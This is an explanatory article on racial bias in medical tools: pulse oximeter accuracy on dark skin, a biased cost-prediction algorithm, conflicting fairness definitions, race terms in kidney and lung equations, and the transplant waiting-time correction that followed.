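Martin and colleagues found that the effect of dark skin on oximeter accuracy depended on the patient's saturation. All five models read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low, and they gave higher readings on dark skin. Near the top of the range, this difference partly cancelled the existing error, and dark-skinned patients had fewer false alarms. Near the decision threshold, it made the error worse. An average over all patients can hide this pattern. The American College of Cardiology (2025) reported on a hospital study in which oximeters read slightly low overall, yet 20 percent of readings were too high, and that share differed between skin tones.

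The usual measure of accuracy hides it too. Regulators and standards bodies judge oximeters by the root mean square error, which combines the average error m with the scatter s:

$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$$

This measure is 4.63 for the pooled data on Black patients. Reducing their average error from 1.16 to the 0.44 found in White patients would lower it only to 4.50, because scatter contributes much more to it than average error does. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in this measure across skin tones, although the rates of missed low oxygen differed severalfold.

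### Thirty-four oximeters in the laboratory

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) describes a test of 34 models on healthy adults, whose saturation the researchers lowered in a controlled way from 100 to 70 percent. Each model was tested on at least 24 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. Eleven models read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole range, while the other 23 did not. One might expect every model to read higher on dark skin if pigment distorts the light in every LED oximeter.

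| Test | Models that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| International standard of 2017 (root mean square error of 4 points or less) | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 (3 points or less) | 22 |
| Expected new international standard, with a limit on the difference between skin tones | 21 |
| Expected new FDA criteria | 1 |

The result for the 23 is encouraging, but a good result for any single model is weak evidence because a quarter of 24 participants is only six people. When the researchers simulated different choices of participants, 18 of the 34 models could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. More models passed with larger groups, so some failures under the expected FDA criteria probably reflect small samples rather than bad devices.

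The bias looks more widespread in hospital patients than in laboratory volunteers, and the most plausible of several possible explanations is blood flow. Volunteers usually have warm fingers and a strong pulse, but patients in intensive care may have low blood pressure or be taking drugs that narrow their blood vessels, so less blood reaches the fingertip. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that poor blood flow makes the effect of skin tone worse. An oximeter that passes laboratory tests could therefore still perform poorly in hospital patients.

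Hospital records also have a timing problem, because a patient's oxygen can change between the reading and the blood sample. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review that rated 28 of 44 studies at high risk of bias, noted that this delay varied in the retrospective hospital studies. A delay makes the two measurements agree less well for everybody, but it would create a racial gap only if one group's oxygen changed more in the interval, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Selection is a more serious concern. Doctors take arterial blood when they are worried, perhaps because a patient looks worse than the reading suggests, so the records may contain too many cases in which the two measurements disagree.

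Records from many wards also combine readings from many device models, so a minority of badly biased models could produce an overall gap. Martin and colleagues avoided several of these problems because they knew which model they were using, measured skin tone and drew blood at the time of the reading. All five models they tested still showed the bias, which suggests that messy records don't fully explain the hospital findings. But these were cheap devices for home use, so the result may not apply to hospital bedside monitors.

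Some laboratory studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone because of how they analysed their data. The systematic review describes two such early volunteer studies, both of which relied on correlation. Correlation shows whether two measurements rise and fall together, so it can miss a constant error. If a device read exactly three points too high for every dark-skinned person, its readings for them would still correlate perfectly with arterial saturation.

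### What regulators ask manufacturers to show

The international standard requires data from only ten people and does not specify their skin tone. The FDA went a little further in 2013, recommending that manufacturers include at least two "darkly pigmented" participants or 15 percent of the group, whichever is larger, so a group of ten would include at least two.

The recommendation was voluntary, and few manufacturers gave any sign of following it. Most oximeters reach the US market through clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is similar enough to an earlier one. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance. Sleep Review reports that Ferryman and colleagues, writing in the medical journal JAMA, searched 767 of these summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. They found at least one term in 4.1 percent of summaries from 1996 to 2012, 13.8 percent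 from 2013 to 2015, and 25 percent (67 of 268) from 2016 to 2024.

A word search is a rough measure of compliance. A manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary. Many summaries that did contain a term described participants only as "dark" or "light", or gave their ethnicity, which doesn't establish that the test covered a wide range of skin tones. Even so, a hospital that checked the public summaries before buying could not have learned from most of them how well a model worked on dark skin.

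In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement for its 2013 guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends at least 150 participants with 20 to 24 pairs of measurements each, or at least 3,000 pairs in total. MedTech Dive reported that manufacturers would spread participants across three skin-tone groups, using both the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, and an objective measurement. At least a quarter of participants should be in the darkest group, so a study of 150 would include at least 38 people with dark skin, compared with the two required in a study of ten under the 2013 guidance. The draft also limits how much the average error may vary with skin tone.

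Those limits may be too loose. Martin and colleagues point out that in the range of saturation they studied, the draft would allow a variation of 1.5 percentage points across 100 degrees of typology angle. The worst model they tested differed by about that much, and even the smaller differences they found came with large gaps in missed cases. The criteria could be lax even though only one of 34 models met them as expected, because a good device can fail by chance in a small study, and a device can pass in a large study despite a modest average error that still matters at a threshold. A direct limit on missed low oxygen in each skin-tone group would address the harm better, though it would require many measurements from people whose oxygen is close to the cut-off.

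The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without substantial changes. Undark (2025) reported that their manufacturers could submit new data for a review that the agency intends to complete within 30 days, and that the FDA proposed to publish a list of the reviewed models. The draft would not require manufacturers to submit data, because even final FDA guidance is a recommendation.

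The FDA has not finalised its draft guidance. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency made the final version a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, to be published if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 recommendation remains in place.

### The same comparison applied to a target

A reference measurement can also show that a tool is estimating the wrong thing. The best-known case is software that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one such program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically entered the hospital's programme of extra help.

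Sjoding and colleagues compared the actual blood oxygen levels of patients with the same oximeter reading. A year earlier, Obermeyer and colleagues had compared how sick patients with the same risk score were, mainly by counting the active chronic illnesses in each patient's record. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such illnesses, 26 percent more than the 3.8 among White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to get the same help.

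This happened because the program predicted cost, about equally well for both groups, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

The count of illnesses is a weaker reference than arterial blood. Doctors can record an illness only if they see the patient, so people with poor access to care will have too few diagnoses on file. That would make Black patients look healthier than they are, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one. The researchers therefore also checked results that depend less on a doctor's judgement, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At equal scores, these were worse in Black patients too. Anyone who audits AI advice must also choose a reference, often when no laboratory test is available.

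Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of the bias. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Equal treatment of equally ill patients at that hospital would have required the higher share, but a repair can be worthwhile without reaching it.

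To repair the algorithm, the researchers changed what it was trained to predict. They trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the illness model. The researchers also contacted the program's manufacturer, which checked the finding in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

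## Reanalyses of keeping, dropping or replacing race

Retraining the cost software was a form of reanalysis, in which researchers recalculate results from existing records under a different rule. Others have reanalyzed race corrections by keeping the race term, deleting it, refitting the formula without it, or replacing it with another measurement. The patients are the same each time, so any change in the results comes from the rule. Such studies are cheap and can cover hundreds of thousands of people, but they can't show whether doctors would act differently on the new numbers. Researchers also can't use them to choose the fairest version without first picking a definition of fairness, and the usual definitions conflict.

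### Three definitions of fairness

A tool is calibrated within groups if its estimates are right on average in each group. If it estimates a 10 percent risk of a disease for 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 White patients, about 100 patients in each group should have the disease. For eGFR, the average estimate in each group should match the average measured filtration rate.

The equal error rates definition compares people who have the same true condition. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the tool flags as ill, and the false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom it misses. The definition requires both rates to be the same in every group.

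An equation is blind to race if it gives the same result for two patients who differ only in their recorded race. The 2021 kidney equation does this, but the 2009 equation doesn't.

Imagine a blood test for a disease that is more common in group B than in group A. Each group has 1,000 people. In both groups, half of the people who test positive have the disease, and so do a tenth of those who test negative. Doctors treat everyone who tests positive.

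| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 200 | 400 |
| Test positive and are ill | 100 | 200 |
| Test negative and are ill | 80 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 820 (12%) | 200 of 740 (27%) |
| False-negative rate | 80 of 180 (44%) | 60 of 260 (23%) |

Doctors here use the test without considering group, and the risks of 50 and 10 percent are exactly right in both groups. But a healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get needless treatment as one in group A, and doctors miss ill people in group A nearly twice as often as in group B. They could lower group A's false-negative rate to 23 percent by also treating about 385 of its 800 people with negative tests, chosen at random. But they would then be treating the groups differently, and group A's false-positive rate would rise to 54 percent, twice that of group B.

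Other numbers would give the same kind of result. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, and v the share of flagged people who are ill. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and for each of those people it also flags (1 − v)/v healthy ones. Dividing by the healthy share of the group gives the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

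If the positive predictive value v is the same in two groups but the prevalence p differs, the groups can't match on both false-negative rate and false-positive rate, unless the tool produces no false positives or detects no cases.

Blindness to race conflicts with calibration when the same finding implies different risks in different groups. If a negative test left a 10 percent risk in group A and a 20 percent risk in group B, a blind tool would give everyone with a negative test the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one group. Someone has to decide which errors matter most for the decision at hand.

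### The kidney equation without its race term

Inker and colleagues tested the 2021 equation and several alternatives on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies that had measured filtration directly. The table gives the median error in points, where a point is 1 mL/min per 1.73 square metres.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
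| 2009 creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |
| Cystatin C alone, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |

The first three rows show how the choice about race affects error when creatinine is the only marker. Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had done, left nearly all of the error with Black patients. Refitting the equation split the error between the groups, but the gap stayed at 7.6 points. Inker and colleagues think the refitted version may be more equitable because it averages the difference across everyone. But it also gives non-Black patients an error they didn't have before, which could lead doctors to miss some kidney disease.

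The race term was too large for these participants, although it had fitted the 2009 data by design. Some of the overshoot may come from differences in how the studies measured filtration. When the researchers adjusted for those differences, the 2009 equation's estimates became accurate for Black participants and too low for the others, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

A different measure of accuracy reverses the ranking. Kidney specialists often use the share of estimates that fall within 30 percent of measured filtration, since larger errors may affect care. With the 2009 equation, 85.1 percent of estimates for Black participants and 89.5 percent for the others met that standard. With the 2021 creatinine equation, the figures were 87.2 and 86.5 percent. The newer equation therefore had the smaller gap between groups in large errors, while the older one had the smaller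 gap in average error, so the same paper can be cited to argue that either is fairer.

The answer also depends on how well the patients' kidneys work. Physician's Weekly describes a study by Zelnick and colleagues of 1,658 Black patients with chronic kidney disease. The 2009 equation overestimated their measured filtration by 3.1 points on average, and the same equation without the race term underestimated it by 1.7. Deleting the term roughly halved the size of the error in this study, though it had nearly doubled it in the data that Inker and colleagues used.

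The most likely reason is that the race term is a percentage, so deleting it takes more points off a high estimate than off a low one. The Black participants in the Inker validation data had fairly healthy kidneys, with an average measured filtration of 84, while the average estimate in Zelnick's patients was 44. Among patients with a measured filtration of 20 to 25, just above the transplant threshold, the equation's estimates were 5.1 points too high with the race term and 1.3 too high without it. Removing the term can therefore make an equation less accurate across all patients but more accurate for those whose care depends on the result. Over a median follow-up of four years, Zelnick's patients reached an estimate below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the term. This is a difference in calculated dates, however, and some of these patients would have had other illnesses that ruled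 out a transplant.

Counting everyone who crosses a threshold gives a more mixed picture. AJMC's *Study Examines Clinical Implications of Removing Race From eGFR in CKD* (2020) reports that deleting the old race term for 9,522 Black adults in a national survey raised the share with chronic kidney disease by 3.5 percentage points, to 18.4 percent. It also raised the share eligible for the transplant waiting list from 0.66 to 0.71 percent. But the change ruled out an additional 2.1 percent as kidney donors, far more people than it made eligible for the list. Some of those people might have given a kidney to a relative.

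### Replacing race with a second blood marker

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter out. Its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, so an equation that uses it relies less on a stand-in for muscle. Consistent with this, a 2012 equation that used both markers had a race multiplier of 1.080, compared with 1.159 in the 2009 creatinine equation, and the equation based on cystatin C alone had no race term.

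In the tests by Inker and colleagues, combining the markers without race cut the gap in average error from 7.6 points to 3.0. About 91 percent of estimates in both groups fell within 30 percent of measured filtration. The combined equation did better than the 2021 creatinine equation on both average error and large errors. The definitions of fairness still conflict in principle, but the conflict matters less when errors are smaller. Cystatin C alone had the smallest gap, 0.8 points, but its estimates varied more, and only 84.6 percent of those for Black participants fell within 30 percent of measured filtration.

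Other studies mostly agree. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, which followed people in England with moderate kidney disease, found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate in Black than in White people, but found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Removing the Black race factor from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in the study's Black participants, another sign that the American multiplier doesn't work well outside the United States. A review of US validations, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, put the average error of the combined equations at 1.8 points for both Black and non-Black people. But it had only five validations to draw on, and the margin of uncertainty for Black people ran from 6.1 points in one direction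 to 2.6 in the other. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues left out sex as well as race. Their equation was more accurate than the usual ones in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa.

The main evidence against using cystatin C alone comes from Zelnick's patients, in whom a cystatin C equation overestimated filtration by 5.6 points, worse than the 2009 creatinine equation with its race term. A marker that works well in a mixed population may do poorly in people who are already ill, which is a reason to use cystatin C alongside creatinine.

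Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a more equal result. *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (Leigh, 2022) describes a study in which Ku and colleagues measured the time from a patient's eGFR reaching 20, when transplant waiting time can start to build up, to kidney failure. With the race-free creatinine equation, the average was 23 months for 350 Black patients and 22 months for 122 White patients. With the combined equation, it was 21 months for 289 Black patients and 26 months for 152 White patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the pattern could be due to chance.

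The pattern, if real, has a plausible explanation. Some research suggests that chronic kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients, so listing everyone at the same true filtration would give them less time before their kidneys fail. The creatinine equation tends to underestimate their filtration, which would list them earlier and make up some of the difference. It would be odd to rely on an error to do this. An earlier study by Ku suggested making the adjustment openly, by registering Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function. That would move race from the formula to the threshold, and people who object to race in the equation might well object to it there too.

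### Whose lungs count as normal

Researchers can measure kidney filtration and see which equation comes closest. They can't choose between lung equations this way, because the dispute is over which healthy people to compare a patient with. The 2012 race-based equations from the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, compared patients with healthy people of the same racial group. The group's newer equations use the same data to calculate what is in effect a weighted average across groups. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that in April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the professional body for lung specialists, recommended switching to the newer equations.

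Researchers then applied both sets of equations to test results from 369,077 people and used a national survey to project the effects on the US population. The table shows the net change after removing race.

| Decision or finding | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak lung function without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
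| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment, among workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

Removing race from lung-function equations makes Black people's lungs appear less healthy and White people's healthier. This can increase payments to Black veterans with damaged lungs, but it can also keep Black applicants from getting firefighting jobs. Of the 216,000 Black veterans who would gain, about two in five would receive an extra $4,110 a year and about 3 percent an extra $27,600. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

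Surgeons who saw race-neutral spirometry results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. This could spare some patients an operation their lungs couldn't tolerate but deny others a cure. The effect on lung transplants was small. With race-neutral results, Black and Asian candidates on the 2020 US waiting list would have moved up 21 places on average, shortening their wait by about four days. The allocation score introduced in 2023 no longer uses spirometry.

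Changes on this scale did not make the results much more or much less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the C statistic. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or a hospital stay, this is the chance that a person who has the outcome had a worse lung result than a person who doesn't. Switching equations changed it by 0.011 at most. But the C statistic averages over every possible cut-off, and care depends on a few particular ones. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, removing race caught more of the Black people who went on to have problems and also raised more false alarms among them. Among White and Hispanic people, it caught fewer of those who went on to have problems and raised fewer false alarms.

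*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* argues for keeping race terms because models predict lung function less well without them, and suggests that race-neutral equations may overdiagnose Black people. The loss of accuracy shows that average lung function differs between groups, but not that the difference is healthy. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* names childhood air pollution and poor nutrition as more plausible causes than innate differences. If people who count as healthy in the reference data grew up breathing polluted air, a race-based equation will treat the effect of that air as normal for their group.

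A more useful test is whether adjusting for race helps to identify people who are ill. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on lung scans. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race. These findings favour removing race from the equations, but they do not prove that any particular new diagnosis is right. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to race-neutral equations raised the assessed severity of disease for 22.8 percent of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3 percent of White patients, with almost nobody moving the other way.

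### The argument from prediction

The most general defence of race terms comes from economics. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that doctors should treat race like any other variable and use it if knowing it changes the probability of illness.

Suppose a treatment does more good than harm for patients whose risk is above 10 percent. Two equally large groups have the same test results, but the risk is 6 percent in one group and 16 percent in the other. A model that ignores race estimates everyone's risk at 11 percent, so doctors treat everyone and on balance harm the first group. If the risks are 4 and 14 percent, the model's estimate is 9 percent, so doctors treat nobody and the second group misses a treatment that would help it. With race in the model, doctors make the better choice for each group in both cases. Manski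 and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, patients of all races benefit and nobody has to give up anything for somebody else.

The reasoning is sound if the model's probabilities are right for each group, there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies, and health is the only thing at stake.

Even then, the benefit may be small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* that including race made risk estimates considerably more accurate but produced surprisingly modest clinical gains. Race changes a decision only if it moves a patient's estimate across the threshold, and most patients who cross were already close to it. The benefits and harms of treatment are equal at the threshold, so a patient with an 11 percent risk gains little from treatment that becomes worthwhile at 10 percent.

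This reassurance doesn't extend to scarce goods. The cut-off for a transplant list excludes patients who would still benefit from a kidney, so someone who narrowly misses it may lose a great deal. *Predictably unequal* makes a similar ethical distinction between using race to help someone decide whether to take a statin and using it to move that person up or down a queue for a donor organ. An argument that supports the first use can fail for the second. The race term in the kidney equation affected both kinds of decision, because the same eGFR guided a patient's drug doses and access to the waiting list.

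### When the other data are worse for one group

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) makes a narrower case for race terms that is harder to dismiss. Obermeyer had earlier helped to expose racial bias in algorithms by leading the study of the cost software. The researchers used data on 77,836 adults, mostly recruited from community health centres in the southeastern United States, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

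A family history of the disease usually signals higher risk. Reporting one was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants but 0.98 times the odds among Black participants, so it didn't help the model predict cancer in Black participants. Black participants were less likely to report a family history and more likely to say they didn't know, even though they had higher cancer rates. This is probably because a blank in their record often meant that nobody had asked or that the family had never had a diagnosis.

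A race-blind model treats a blank family history as no family history and underestimates Black participants' risk. The second model used race both as a factor of its own and to adjust the weight of family history. This raised the share of Black people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent, which could bring more of them screening. The pattern persisted after income, education and insurance were added to the analysis. But the model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely improved, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Most of the benefit came from raising the estimates for Black participants as a group.

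Adjusting for race also has a weakness, because it applies a group average to individuals. A Black woman may know for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, but the adjusted model will give that fact almost no weight, because such reports were uninformative for Black participants on average. A race term can't help her, but better questions about family history would. Zink and colleagues accept that medicine should aim for better data, and they warn that race terms can fail if the model learns from a biased target. Until the data improve, deleting the term wouldn't make anyone's records more accurate, and could mean less screening for people who need it.

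Removing race has a similar effect in breast cancer risk prediction. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that when race was removed from a model that guides decisions about extra screening, the model identified fewer of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced disease and more of the Asian and White women who did.

### When adding race helps some groups and not others

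Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, built models to estimate the three-year risk of recurrence for 4,230 patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer in southern California. Patients whose risk was above 5 percent counted as high-risk. This low threshold made sense because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

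Adding race changed the share of recurrences the model missed from 3.1 to 7.9 percent in White patients, from 8.3 to 7.0 percent in Black patients, from 10.0 to 1.6 percent in Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and from 12.0 to 9.2 percent in Hispanic patients. It also considerably improved calibration for Black patients. But the gap in false-positive rates between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, mainly because the model with race flagged 82 percent of the Asian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer didn't return. The conflict in the blood test example therefore also occurs with real patients.

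Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on most measures. Their data support this better for some groups than for others. About 60 of the Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 10.0 to 1.6 percent is roughly five people. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms. Adding race raised net benefit for Asian and Hispanic patients and lowered it slightly for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely was better than using any of the models.

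The argument from prediction assumes that the probabilities are correct, so these results don't refute it, but they do show how much it depends on that assumption. With a few hundred patients in a group, adding the right variable to a model can still lead to somewhat worse decisions for the people it was meant to help.

### The case against, and what could take race's place

Critics of race terms have objections that better statistics wouldn't resolve. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, two of them, Jones and Cerdeña, reply to Manski that when doctors use race, they lend authority to the idea that it is real, with effects well beyond medicine. No reanalysis of patient records can measure that harm, so the comparison leaves it out, though it may be large. The false belief about muscle mass lasted for two decades partly because it was built into a formula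 that seemed to work.

Racial categories also miss differences among people who share a label. Manski concedes this but thinks an imperfect predictor is better than none. He and Mullahy think medicine will need to use race only until it has better measures of people's genes and surroundings.

The two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Both would prefer to measure whatever race stands in for, and they differ over what to do until someone can. Khor and colleagues point to clinical models in which researchers replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy in any group, including the calculator for urinary infections in children. Cystatin C can largely replace race in estimating kidney function. Nobody has a comparable substitute for predicting the recurrence of colorectal cancer, and a good one for assessing lung function would need a record of the air a person breathed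 as a child.

A model that leaves race out still needs to be checked for differences by race. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models trained with and without race to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. It found that including race might cause the model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups, and suggested that race may be more useful for auditing such models than for making the predictions. A hospital that stopped recording race could not detect the 7.6-point gap in the 2021 kidney equation.

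## How the kidney correction was withdrawn and what followed

Many US hospitals dropped the race term in 2020, while kidney specialists were still arguing about accuracy and more than a year before the 2021 equation appeared. The pressure came largely from students and doctors who objected to the use of race itself, regardless of its effect on the average error.

### From petitions to a national recommendation

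*Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* (Boutin-Foster, Clare and colleagues, 2023) describes the campaigns to remove the race term from the kidney equations. Scholars such as Dorothy Roberts had called for an end to race-based medicine much earlier, and in 2019 Eneanya and colleagues questioned the kidney equations. Students then persuaded the University of Washington School of Medicine to remove the term in May 2020. In San Francisco, four doctors led a similar effort at the city's public hospital and the University of California, with a petition that had 700 signatures in late June. The covid-19 pandemic's heavy toll on Black communities also pushed hospitals to examine their own practices.

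Each hospital that dropped the correction on its own changed only its own results, so a Black patient who changed hospitals could appear to gain or lose kidney function. At the Boston-based hospital group Mass General Brigham, which switched before any national recommendation, one in three Black patients moved to a different category of kidney function, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

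In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patient charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, the specialists' professional body, formed a joint task force. Mohottige and colleagues report that it considered 26 ways of estimating filtration, some with race and some without, and heard testimony from patients, trainees and clinicians. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, lists the task force's six criteria: accuracy against measured filtration, whether laboratories could standardize the test, how easily they could adopt the equation, how diverse its source data were, how it would affect care and research, and how well it served patients.

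People who wanted to keep the term warned the task force that lower estimates could lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy, and could keep those patients from getting metformin (a diabetes drug with an eGFR cut-off) or joining clinical trials. Those who wanted to remove it answered that Black Americans already had far more kidney failure and worse access to specialists and transplants, and that an equation that made their kidneys look healthier added to that harm.

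The societies announced the outcome on 23 September 2021 in a press release, *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021). The task force told all US laboratories to adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately, and called for a national effort to make cystatin C testing more common. The equation combining both markers was more accurate, but every laboratory could calculate the creatinine version from a test it already ran. Healio (2021), a medical news service, quoted the task force's warning that earlier recommendations had "taken years, if not decades, to implement".

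### The transplant network's ban

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant waiting list, can give orders to every hospital that transplants kidneys, whereas professional societies can only recommend. Its board voted on 27 June 2022 to prohibit any eGFR formula with a race term for its purposes, and the ban took effect a month later. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) points out that hospitals could use any formula without race.

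The ban was not retroactive, so a Black patient who had joined the list in 2021 kept the start date the old equation had produced. That date matters because candidates who have waited longer generally get kidneys sooner. Healio (2022) reported at the time of the vote that two of the network's committees were already working on a way to restore lost waiting time.

*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) sets out the plan the committees took to the board. They had first proposed a voluntary correction because they expected large hospitals with long lists to resist the work. Public comments strongly favoured making it compulsory. If only willing hospitals took part, a patient's credit would depend on where that patient had registered. The committees made the correction compulsory, and the board approved the rule unanimously on 5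 December 2022.

The policy came into force on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran the network under a federal contract. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a press release about the later evaluation, wrongly dates the announcement to December 2023 instead of December 2022.

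### Proving a delay with an old blood test

To get credit, a candidate had to be on the list as Black or African American and have an old eGFR result that was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. In Poff's examples, a patient whose eGFR drops from 22 to 19 when the race term is removed qualifies, but one whose eGFR drops from 14 to 11 doesn't. The second patient's result was under 20 either way, so it isn't evidence that the race term kept anyone off the list.

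The requirement is narrower than it looks. If m is the race multiplier and E is the eGFR without it, a useful blood test must satisfy

$$E \le 20 < m \times E$$

With the 2009 equation's multiplier of 1.159, E, the estimate before the multiplier is applied, must be between about 17.3 and 20. A patient who loses 2 points a year spends roughly 16 months in that range, and one who loses 4 points a year spends about eight. Someone had to have tested the patient's blood during those months, and the hospital had to find the result years later.

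A single old laboratory report could be enough, because large commercial laboratories used to print one eGFR for Black patients and another for everyone else. If the laboratory had printed only the race-adjusted figure, the hospital could recalculate it with any race-free equation. These two methods don't always give the same date. For the 50-year-old man in the earlier threshold example, the 2021 equation would have given a later date than the old equation's non-Black figure.

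Once the network accepted the evidence, it moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that blood test, even if the candidate had not yet registered. In one respect this is more generous than the ordinary rules, under which waiting time based on eGFR can't begin before registration. Suppose two men, one Black and one White, each have an eGFR of 19 without the race term in December 2020. Neither is on dialysis, and their doctors don't refer them until December 2022. The White man's waiting time starts from zero in 2022. The Black man's old report lists an eGFR of 22 with the race term and 19 without it, so he is credited with two years.

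Some committee members raised a version of this problem and wanted to exclude candidates who had qualified by starting dialysis. Late referral might have delayed those patients, and it happens to people of every race. Others replied that the inflated eGFR could itself have caused the late referral. In the example, the White man's doctor saw a 19 and failed to act, while the Black man's doctor saw a 22 and had less reason to act. The committees kept dialysis patients in but required that the result cross 20. That requirement ties the credit to the formula, though it can't show that a patient's doctor would have referred them any sooner.

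The committees also considered giving every affected candidate the same amount of time, but rejected this because the actual delays varied widely. A flat credit would have been wrong for most people, but it would have included patients whose records had been lost.

### Who got time back and who didn't

Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counts 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients in the first year. The median gain was 1.7 years of waiting time, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. One woman told Good Morning America that her waiting-time start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

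Most Black candidates received no correction to their waiting time. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that the transplant researcher Jesse Schold found corrections on 32 percent of Black candidates' listings in the year after the mandate. This low share does not necessarily mean that hospitals failed, because some candidates never lost time to the formula. For example, some had sudden kidney failure, and others were not diagnosed until they needed emergency dialysis. It is still unclear how many candidates did lose time but couldn't prove it.

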